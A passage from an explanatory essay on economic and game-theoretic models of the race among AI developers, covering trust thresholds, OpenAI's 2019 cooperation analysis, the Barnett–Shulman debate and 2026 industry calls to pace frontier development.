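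| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 28% | −0.13 |

With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built the system. But a firm that quit while the other four kept racing would have an expected payoff of −0.26, compared with −0.13 if it stayed in the race. Even the monopolist takes some risk, because it is impatient.

The table also shows why extra resources can help or hurt safety. In both models, more resources bring AGI sooner, so its consequences count for more today. With few firms, those consequences are good on average, so each firm has more to lose from a disaster and shifts toward safety. With many firms, they are bad on average unless the firm itself wins, so each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of resources on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. A government that restricted computing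 power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous.

The same reasoning explains why one firm's caution can slow the others. If a firm credibly commits to being slower and safer, its rivals have more time and less reason to fear that it will cause a disaster. They expect more from letting the race continue, so they hurry less. In the simplified model, two firms that have ten units each both put 21% into speed. If one commits to 15%, the other's best reply is just under 20%. Both gain, but the rival gains much more. The cautious firm's payoff rises from 0.146 to 0.150, while its rival's rises to 0.217. Committing to 10% would leave the cautious firm worse off than making no commitment.

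### How much the race adds to shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for first place and how much from firms ignoring the harm to one another. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of *N* companies chooses what share of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Moving slowly leaves more time for safety research at each stage. A company will accept another month of delay only if that month lowers the accumulated danger by at least

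*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The first term, *r*, is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a payoff is worth for each month it is delayed. The second arises because each company counts only 1/*N* of the danger it adds. The third comes from competition for the prize, where *κ* measures how much arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, while for a monopolist only the first remains.

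In this calculation, three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Removing only the contest would lower the chance to 12%, while having the companies still compete but take into account all the danger they add would lower it to 33%. Competition and disregard for the danger each do much less damage alone, because a company that ignores most of the danger will take large risks for a small advantage.

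The percentages deserve little weight. The 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The interaction between the forces is more believable. The calculation also leaves out customers and the public, so even the common rule could set too fast a pace for society.

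In this model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Spillovers from capability research would therefore remove the reason to race, even though spillovers from safety research discourage firms from doing enough of it. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

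### One prize

In all three models, the winner receives a large reward. Choi and colleagues describe why arriving first might matter so much. Early users supply data that improves the product, a company with better AI can use it to build the next version faster, and customers find it hard to leave a system that has learned their habits. Yet OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT did not give it the whole market, since Anthropic later won many large corporate customers.

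*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions the idea that the first to build AGI takes everything. Even with a system that did what its builder wanted, the winner would still face other dangers, such as catastrophic misuse, so being first would not guarantee the benefits of AGI.

The results depend heavily on this assumption. In Gan's calculation, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. Halving the strength of the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the chance to 81%.

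The size of the prize also affects whether one company's caution leads others to slow down. When one company slows, the others have a better chance of winning, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe. With three or more companies, though, the contest among those still racing also becomes closer, which makes speed more valuable. Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a little restraint only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of companies. With two companies, rivals always slow down. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. Restraint by one company therefore slows a race among several companies less reliably than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result suggests.

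### When safety becomes cheaper

In the 2016 model, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. In practice, some precautions slow a company down much less, and safety work that makes a product more reliable may even help it win. The race argument applies only to precautions that slow a company down substantially, such as delaying the release of a finished AI model for months of testing.

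Research can also reduce how much firms must give up to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the 2016 model, interprets a high *µ* as a world in which firms give up only a small part of their score to reach a given level of safety. In the 2016 model, a higher *µ* always lowers the risk, which might suggest that better safety methods reliably help, even in a race.

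Other models are less encouraging, because firms can use an improvement in safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Requiring each company to put 25% of its computing power into safety, instead of 5%, cuts the chance to about 54%, but the companies then put all the rest into capability research.

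In the simplified model above, firms can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance by putting more of their resources into speed. Suppose the advance halves the danger at every level of speed, and each firm has one unit of resources. With two firms, the share going into speed rises from 24% to 46%, and the risk of disaster falls by less than one percentage point. With five firms, the share rises from 27% to 55%, and the risk increases slightly, from 26.7% to 27.3%. The risk increases only if firms are already racing at a loss. This doesn't mean safety research is generally useless, but its effect depends on how strongly firms are competing when it arrives.

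### A catastrophe that hurts everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe can fail to restrain competing firms in the way that fear of nuclear war is supposed to restrain governments. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. If a firm considers falling behind as bad as dying, a race that will probably kill everyone still looks better to it than dropping out. In the 2016 model, such a firm has high enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy they depend on.

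Fudenberg and Koh find that shared danger can end a race between two firms, under strict conditions. In their model, further development raises profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of disaster. Each firm then prefers to stop if its rival does. If the rival continues, the danger remains and a firm that stops also falls behind, so it may prefer to continue.

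The firms solve this problem if each can immediately see when the other stops and knows the other is rational. When further development is no longer worth the risk, a firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms detect a stop too slowly, or have too little trust in each other's rationality, they can keep racing until disaster is certain. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust, increasing its speed can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

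These findings don't necessarily conflict with the 2016 result that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different information. A firm has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is almost as capable, but a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. Requiring AI companies to be more open could therefore encourage them to hurry or to stop, depending on what they have to reveal. OpenAI's 2019 analysis of cooperation discusses the same problem of trust and lists five factors that make cooperation more likely.

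### When competition makes firms too slow

Competition can also delay a release too long. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first. An early release wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm can withdraw it. The two systems use similar methods, so a fault in one suggests a fault in the other.

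If private tests are accurate, the firms learn nothing new from an early release. They would be collectively better off if they waited, but each may release early to keep the other from getting ahead. This race to the bottom is more likely when the systems are similar, because both are then more likely to be safe and worth competing over. Sometimes waiting and rushing are both stable outcomes, and firms rush only because each expects the other to.

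If private tests are poor, firms can instead release too late. They would learn most by releasing their systems, but because knowledge about safety spills over here too, each would rather let the other take the risk and then study the result. As the probability that a system is unsafe increases, releases in the model go from too early to too late. At still higher levels of risk, both firms wait, as they would if they cooperated.

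That last result is the opposite of racing at a loss. In this model, a firm pays for the harm done by its own system and avoids that cost by staying out. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe hurts a firm even if a rival causes it, so staying out offers no protection. Competing firms are therefore more likely to hold back when the risk is a fault that would mainly hurt the firm responsible, such as a defective product, than when any one developer could cause a catastrophe that hurts all the others.

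## OpenAI's 2019 analysis of cooperation between developers

A developer that slows down for safety may help its rivals more than itself, so it has more reason to be careful if it expects them to be careful too. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined what that expectation depends on in OpenAI's July 2019 paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. OpenAI's shorter companion piece, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, explains the argument more plainly and adds examples.

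The same three people gave an interview to 80,000 Hours earlier that year, on the day OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model. In the interview, *Whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, Askell said that people in AI policy had begun to move from describing problems to looking for mechanisms that could solve them. The paper follows that pattern, first explaining why competition might erode safety, then listing five things that make cooperation more likely and proposing four strategies.

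### How competition weakens the ordinary incentives

Askell and colleagues accept that customers, courts and regulators already give companies reasons to make safe products, and that many people at AI companies would want to avoid doing harm anyway. A company that was certain to be first with a new system would spend as much on safety as these incentives justified. The paper gives five reasons why that amount may be too low for AI.

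Two of the reasons are the gaps in knowledge described earlier. Customers can't judge how safe an AI system is, and developers and regulators may not know much more. Customers could wait to see which systems fail, but that doesn't help if a failure is irreversible. A regulator that can't judge a system's risk may be far too strict with it or far too lenient.

Another reason is that AI can harm people who aren't the developer's customers, and liability may not cover that harm. If AI systems make people trust online sources less, courts can't easily determine how much of the lost trust one company caused. Future generations affected by AI can't sue today's developers or take their business elsewhere.

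Regulation is difficult because it requires a detailed understanding of the technology. Companies may also move abroad to avoid a strict national rule, and countries may then compete to attract them. AI systems can act much faster than people, as trading algorithms do in flash crashes, so a slow regulator may respond too late.

The last, more speculative reason is that progress in AI may come in a sudden leap that puts one company many years ahead. A company whose hacking tools were a decade ahead of everyone's defenses might gain more by undermining competitors or seizing resources than by pleasing customers, and a court might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. Askell and colleagues treat such a leap as a hypothesis, though they note that courts and regulators could also fail to keep up with steady but very fast progress.

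Competition weakens the incentives further. As in the 2016 race model, a company moves money from safety to speed when coming first is worth much more than coming second. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same, which produces a race to the bottom.

At worst, companies keep cutting their investment in safety until winning is barely worthwhile, even with the lasting benefits of being first. A company might even release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's system to harm it more.

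OpenAI gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a company releases an image-recognition model before its engineers have finished testing it under real conditions, because the company fears that a competitor will take the niche. In the other, a company puts AI software into drones and meets the official limit on failures, but knows that a popular feature for explaining the software's decisions is reassuring and misleading. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, and similar products from rivals also go unnoticed until there is a catastrophe. The drone case would be harder to prevent because the company obeys the existing rule.

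If competition has this effect, one would expect to see it in many industries. Drug companies, for example, also profit from reaching the market early. Askell discussed this problem in a talk at Harvard in April 2019, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019). OpenAI's paper argues that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug so costly for its maker that competition can't push safety below a tolerable level. Askell and colleagues consider this the most plausible explanation but don't test it. If they are right, competition is dangerous mainly where the other incentives are weak, and AI developers should become more careful as those incentives get stronger.

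### Companies that cooperate still compete

Askell and colleagues define cooperation narrowly. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level and defects if it doesn't. A cooperating company can still try to build better products and take customers from its rivals. For instance, two developers could both test their new models for two months before release and compete on everything else.

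When every company defects, each holds about the same place in the race as if all had been careful, but with a riskier product. They face a collective action problem because each expects to do better by defecting, even though all would gain if all cooperated.

Some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, companies would earn more if they all raised their prices, but customers benefit because they don't. Antitrust law is meant to preserve this kind of competition. Pollution is also a collective action problem, but one in which the failure to cooperate hurts the public. Askell and colleagues put a safety race in the same category as pollution if it leaves safety below both what is best for society and what the companies themselves would prefer.

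This limits what cooperation can achieve. In the earlier example, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm spends only $4 million on safety even without rivals, although $9 million would be best for society. If a race pushed several such firms down to $1 million each, an agreement could bring them back to $4 million. They would have no commercial reason to agree on $9 million, unless one firm's accidents also hurt the others. Liability or regulation would have to close the gap between $4 million and $9 million.

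### The trust threshold

Askell and colleagues simplify the decision to a game between two companies, each of which either cooperates or defects. One company's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **Company defects** | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own judgment, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating pays if its expected value is higher than that of defecting:

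*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side and those with 1 − *p* to the other gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

The left side is what the company gains by being careful when its rival is careful too, multiplied by the probability of that happening. The right side is what it loses by being careful alone, multiplied by the probability that its rival defects. Solving for *p* gives

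*p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

The fraction is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival's cooperation at which cooperating is worthwhile for the company. The formula holds when *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, that is, when the company prefers to do whatever its rival does.

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. If both test thoroughly, each gets a payoff of 8. If one tests while the other rushes, the careful company gets 0 and the hasty one gets 6. If both rush, each gets 3. So *a* = 8, *b* = 0, *c* = 6 and *d* = 3, and the threshold is

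(3 − 0) / [(8 − 6) + (3 − 0)] = 3/5 = 0.6.

A company that sees a 70% chance of its rival testing can expect 5.6 from testing and 5.1 from rushing, so it tests. At 50%, it can expect 4 from testing and 4.5 from rushing, so it rushes. If both companies put the chance at 50%, both rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 8 each by testing. They rush only because they don't trust each other enough, since neither would gain by rushing if it knew the other would test.

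Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. Both outcomes are stable because neither company wants to rush if the other is careful, or to be the only careful one if the other rushes.

### Five factors that make cooperation more likely

Each of the paper's five factors corresponds to one part of the inequality. The table shows what happens in the example when only one factor changes.

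| Factor | Change | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6, which *p* now exceeds |
| Shared Upside | *a* rises from 8 to 9 | 0.5 |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Low Advantage | *c* falls from 6 to 5 | 0.5 |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls from 3 to 2 | 0.5 |

A footnote in the paper gives the effects of *b* and *c* the wrong way round. The table follows the inequality, which agrees with the paper's main text.

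High Trust means that a company is more confident its rivals will be careful. OpenAI suggests that developers could build this confidence by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and working together on safety benchmarks. If one company shows that it trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return. A loss of trust can spread the same way.

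Shared Upside is the benefit of being careful together. The companion piece gives the example of Risk Salon, a series of events where people who work on fraud, risk and compliance at different companies discuss their methods and all leave better informed. Cooperation is easy in this case because a company gives up little by attending, whereas a developer that delays a model can lose sales.

A company has Low Exposure if it loses little when it is careful and its rival isn't. Under the European Union's RoHS directive, electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that kept using lead, since the other firm couldn't sell there. A condition of market entry can therefore protect careful companies well, but this one was imposed by law, so the example is weak evidence of what companies can achieve by agreement.

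Low Advantage means a company gains little by defecting while its rival cooperates. A manufacturer of USB connectors has no reason to depart from the standard, because its product would be incompatible with most devices. AI developers don't face this penalty for neglecting safety, because a carelessly tested model can work with a customer's software just as well as a carefully tested one. OpenAI's other suggestions are more relevant to AI safety. Developers could make precautions cheaper and easier to adopt, and governments could prohibit violations of the most important standards.

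Shared Downside is the damage companies suffer when they are all careless, such as a loss of public trust in the industry. The companion piece cites the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident. Developers can strengthen this factor, without making anything more dangerous, by finding out how their systems could fail and telling one another.

The effect of a shared danger depends on whether a company can reduce the danger by being careful. Suppose a careless rival creates a risk of disaster that lowers the company's expected payoff by 1, whatever the company does. Both *b* and *d* then fall by 1, so the difference between them is unchanged and the threshold stays at 0.6. Now suppose each careless company adds 1 to the expected harm to each of them. Then *b* is −1, *c* is 5 and *d* is 1, and the threshold falls to 0.4, because the company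 can avoid its own contribution to the danger. Warnings about catastrophe should therefore encourage caution only in companies that think their own conduct affects the risk.

The four payoffs have equal effects in the table only because of the numbers chosen. A change in *a* or *c* matters only if the rival cooperates, and a change in *b* or *d* only if it defects. If *c* were 7.5 and *d* were 4.5, the threshold would be 0.9. Raising *a* by half a point would then lower it to 0.82, while raising *b* by the same amount would lower it only to 0.89. Therefore, when cooperation requires a great deal of trust, increasing the rewards of mutual caution helps more than protecting companies from careless rivals.

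Customers, courts and regulators influence several payoffs at once. If customers pay careful developers 1 more whatever their rivals do, *a* and *b* both rise by 1, and the threshold in the original example falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A fine of 1 on careless developers has the same effect by lowering *c* and *d*. Together the two changes lower the threshold to 0.2. If rewards and fines add up to more than 3, each company does better by being careful even if it is sure its rival won't be. Developers therefore need to trust one another less when markets, liability and regulation already reward safety well.

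### When trust isn't enough

If the advantage of being first is large, a company won't cooperate even if it fully trusts its rival to do so. Suppose a developer that rushes while its rival tests gets 10 instead of 6, perhaps because it wins customers who never leave. If its rival tests, a company then gets 8 from testing and 10 from rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 0 from testing and 3 from rushing. Each company does better by rushing in either case, so they end up in a prisoner's dilemma where both rush and get 3, although both would get 8 if they both tested.

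A penalty can make cooperation possible again. If every developer that rushes pays 2.5, *c* falls to 7.5 and *d* to 0.5, which gives a threshold of

(0.5 − 0) / [(8 − 7.5) + (0.5 − 0)] = 0.5.

A penalty of less than 2 doesn't change anyone's decision, even if it is only slightly less. Between 2 and 3, the threshold is 3 minus the penalty, and above 3 a company tests no matter what it expects its rival to do. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that rush, the fine has to be 5 to have the same effect as a guaranteed penalty of 2.5.

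Askell and colleagues consider stag hunts easier to solve than prisoner's dilemmas, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They expect cooperation to be harder when two leading companies are nearly level, since each then gains more by rushing while the other is careful, and when companies disagree about the danger. A company that sees little risk is more willing to rush, so a more cautious rival has less reason to trust it and expects to suffer more if that company gets ahead.

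Repetition makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two developers face the prisoner's dilemma above every year, without a penalty, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other defects. A company that defects gains 2 in the first year, but in every later year it gets 3 instead of 8. If a payoff next year counts for *δ* times as much as the same payoff this year, cheating doesn't pay when

5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2,

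which is true if *δ* is at least 2/7, or about 29%. Most companies value next year's income more highly than that. Askell and colleagues therefore think that their one-round game probably makes the problem look harder than it is. They make an exception for very rapid progress. If a single release could decide the race, its winner would have little reason to worry about what its rivals did the following year.

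*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same four payoffs to the choice between building superintelligent AI and pausing. In its model, neither side gains or loses anything if both pause. If only one side builds, it gains *W* and the other loses *W*, unless the AI escapes human control, in which case both lose a much larger amount, *H*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. When the probability of losing control is *q*, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qH*. As long as that is positive, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *H*), it becomes a stag hunt, and both sides will pause if each is sure that the other will. If *H* is nine times *W*, this threshold is 10%.

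A pause would be fragile near that point because each side would need a lot of trust in the other. With the same numbers, the trust threshold is (1 − *q*)/(9*q*). When the probability of disaster is 12%, each side has to be at least 81% sure that the other will pause, but at 20% it only has to be 44% sure. These percentages don't carry over to safety investment, because a company that tests its model for longer gives up much less than one that pauses. But the same problem can arise, because companies may all prefer mutual caution without trusting one another enough to act on it.

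Trusting a rival to cooperate can even make a developer less cautious. Suppose *a* = 8, *b* = 4, *c* = 10 and *d* = 3, so that one careless developer prospers but two ruin the market for both. Each company then wants to do the opposite of what its rival does, and it cooperates only if it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is below one third. Askell and colleagues note that their advice about trust doesn't apply to games like this.

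### The four strategies

Askell and colleagues avoid detailed policy proposals because a good idea can do harm if carried out badly. They instead recommend four broad strategies that they expect to substantially strengthen at least one of the five factors without much harm to the others.

The first is to correct mistaken beliefs. Some companies may think they can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. Askell and colleagues credit research on bias in criminal justice software and recommender systems with showing much of the AI community what careless development can do. It also helps if companies know that their rivals share their concerns. The many people who signed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, for example, committed to avoiding an arms race. Hostile talk about competitors can create the distrust it describes. Better information helps companies that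 are in a stag hunt without knowing it, but in a real prisoner's dilemma, a well-informed company would see that it gains by defecting.

Askell and colleagues also want developers to do more research together. They suggest joint work on formal verification (using mathematical proof to check what a system can do), shared datasets for safety research, and defenses against the misuse of AI-generated media. Joint solutions make caution less expensive for each company, and working together lets companies see what the others are doing. Companies may hesitate because their research is hard to separate from their product plans, and antitrust law limits what competitors can do together. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, which shows that close competitors can do some of this work.

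Another strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. Companies could explain how they decide what to publish, allow visitors into their labs, or pay outsiders to find faults in their systems. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up in stages, each in response to the others, so that nobody risks much at any step. They don't recommend complete openness, which could expose private data or help people misuse a system. They also see a warning in the debate over autonomous weapons, where some have refused strict rules because they can't monitor whether others comply.

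OpenAI later adopted a version of this strategy. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The arrangement can increase rivals' trust only if the assessors are free to publish their findings. OpenAI also learns nothing about its rivals from it, so whether they accept similar assessors matters just as much.

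The remaining strategy is to reward careful developers and penalise careless ones. Praise and criticism may have some effect, and governments, charities or customers could add financial rewards. Laws could forbid certain kinds of development. Askell and colleagues also mention giving careful companies early access to the newest computing hardware. They think well-designed incentives would strengthen all five factors at once. Incentives are necessary in the prisoner's dilemma above, because no increase in trust would be enough unless the payoffs changed.

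Companies should be willing to help pay for inspections or a joint safety body if these secure cooperation. In the examples, each company gets 8 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, so each could spend up to 5 on such measures and do no worse than if both defected. But a company would prefer its rivals to pay, so funding the safety body can become another collective action problem.

Askell and colleagues give one example of a company trying to prevent a close race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A credible promise of this kind would give the leader less reason to rush. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to qualify, so a rival had limited grounds for relying on the promise.

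In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also praised competition for driving progress and giving people a choice. This is still its 2019 position that companies can agree on safety and compete on everything else. OpenAI was still proposing a starting point seven years later, which suggests that developers had agreed on few common standards in the meantime.

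### What the analysis assumes

Askell and colleagues leave open whether AI development will produce a collective action problem. They assume that coming first is worth more than coming second, but acknowledge that this won't always be true. If a company can do nearly as well by arriving later with a better product, *c* is smaller and careful companies need less trust. They also assume that a company's best strategy is to take and keep the technical lead, although it might do better to stay close behind the leader, and that safety work speeds development less than other uses of the same money.

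The game allows only two choices, while real companies can be careful to different degrees. A developer that cuts its testing from eight weeks to six has not clearly cooperated or defected, and its rivals may disagree about how to respond. A company can also defect unintentionally because it doesn't foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety. Better information about the risks might help such a company, but more trust won't.

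The analysis also assumes that each company can see and understand what the other does. In practice, an agreement to develop AI responsibly may be so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has broken it. Suppose a company in the repeated game can rush for two years before its rival notices. It gains 2 in each of those years, and *δ* must be at least 53% for cheating to leave it no better off, compared with 29% when the rival notices after one year.

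Companies can also mistake a rival's honest error for cheating. If they permanently stop cooperating at the first sign of carelessness, one misunderstanding can start a race that none of them wanted. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, but a company that expects its rivals to forgive it has less to lose by cheating.

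## Objections to the 2019 analysis and the replies

Little published criticism is directed at the 2019 paper by name. Askell herself raised one objection in the abstract of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, asking why the same dynamic doesn't appear more often in other private markets. The paper discusses this question using the example of drug companies. Other objections come from a wider debate about whether competition traps AI companies in a race. Critics in that debate dispute assumptions the paper relies on, mostly without mentioning it.

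### Developers who share the danger

In May 2025, Matthew Barnett argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI companies aren't in a trap. He was replying to Sharpe, who wrote in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) that everyone might privately consider the race madness, but nobody wants to be the one urging caution.

Barnett argued that AI companies can't push the risk of extinction onto others the way a factory profits from dumping waste in a river while people downstream suffer, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the companies' engineers and investors too. The benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach people far beyond the winning company. He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society pursues faster growth until the extra growth is no longer worth the extra risk of extinction. Barnett thought each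 company's own calculation was already close to society's. If companies seem to be racing, he argued, it is because they disagree about how large the risk is and how much growth is worth.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the 2016 race model, replied in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* that a company considers only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already create. He described an executive who thinks that his competitors are at least as dangerous as he is and that he will be just as dead whichever company causes the disaster. The gains, however, go to whoever is fast. When several companies think this way, the overall risk rises, and each further step looks small by comparison. Ordinary business pressure has the same effect, since a company whose models are months behind may lose money on its sales while competitors earn margins of 50%.

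A hypothetical example shows why sharing the danger may not be enough. Suppose five companies would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each can speed up, which adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe and, whatever the others do, raises its own chance of winning a prize of 20 by ten points. Speeding up adds 1 to a company's expected losses and 2 to its expected winnings, so all five do it. The increases in their chances of winning then cancel out, but the risk has risen by five points, so each company is worse off by 5. This happens even though the example includes no harm to outsiders. Barnett would be right if the prize were below 10, because speeding up would then add more to a company's expected losses than to its expected winnings.

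Barnett's comparison with society also assumes that the gains are spread as widely as the danger. The owner of a winning company runs the same risk of death as anyone else but receives far more money and power if things go well. The owner therefore has reason to accept a risk that most people would refuse.

Barnett conceded that a small lead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that companies may take more risk because of it. His main claim was that the best pace for society isn't much slower than the actual one. He also argued that politicians face pressure to slow AI down, because they get the credit for restricting it while the whole world shares the losses from slower progress.

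Shulman didn't want a permanent ban either, and he doubted that most companies or governments would want one even without competition. But he thought that, without rivals, most AI leaders who expect to build superhuman systems would delay a year or two for safety work as they got close. Neither man estimated what such a delay would be worth to everyone else. Companies could be in a trap and still go at about the right speed for society if the benefits of earlier AI were large enough. Shulman's reply therefore supports the claim that a trap exists better than the claim that it hurts the public.

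### Barnett's test

Barnett suggested a way to test his view. If companies wanted everyone to slow down but felt they could not slow down alone, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone while still going as fast as they could. As of May 2025, he knew of no such lobbying.

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also proposed binding rules for the largest developers, in a proposal addressed mainly to the US federal government. The Decoder reports that the rules would let an agency block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

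On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's companion piece in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

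Support was uneven across companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories on the day it appeared. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, together about three quarters of the total. Another 191 worked at Google and 62 at Meta.

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow but not halt the development of new capabilities until safety research could catch up, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. His plan begins with independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, then moves to coordination among companies and finally among countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).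 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not, and ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

Whether all this counts as lobbying is debatable, since signing an open letter takes very little effort. But according to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. A company that asks officials for a policy is lobbying in the ordinary sense. The request was modest, since it was for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Fortune. A company could support that without giving up any revenue that year. Anthropic's proposed rules are better evidence because they would give an agency power over Anthropic's own models.

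Anthropic and OpenAI therefore did roughly what Barnett said he would expect from companies in a trap. Both also kept developing more capable models, apart from some temporary pauses. By November, OpenAI had admitted outside assessors, which was Amodei's first step, but shared limits on development were harder to obtain.

On the whole, the events of 2026 fit Shulman's account better, but they don't prove that Barnett was wrong in 2025. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Companies that had thought the pace was about right may have changed their minds about the danger, which would fit Barnett's explanation. But the signatories also said competition kept them from slowing down alone, and they said so when they believed they might be close to automating AI research. Shulman had expected AI leaders to want more time at about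 that point.

### Restraint or advantage over rivals

A company that is ahead has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, because it would stay ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* notes that Amodei openly wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

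Anthropic has also asked for measures that would mainly hurt its competitors. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, points out that Anthropic didn't sign a July letter on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Anthropic's own statement three days later, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A crackdown on distillation could reduce real dangers, but it would also make it harder for other companies to catch up.

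A company can both fear a catastrophe and want to keep its lead, so looking for a single motive is probably a mistake. Asking whom each proposal would burden is more useful. Outside evaluators and a regulator with the power to block models would burden Anthropic, while action against distillation would mostly burden others.

The effect of a joint slowdown on companies that are behind matters more for the 2019 analysis than anyone's motive. In the earlier example, each of the two developers got 8 if both tested and 6 if it rushed while the other tested. A company in second place might get only 5 if both tested, because the slowdown would keep it there. It would then do better by rushing, whatever the leader did, and more trust would not change that. An agreement would have to give such a company something in return, such as safety methods it could use for free, or penalise it for refusing.

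### Whether coordination is easier than it looks

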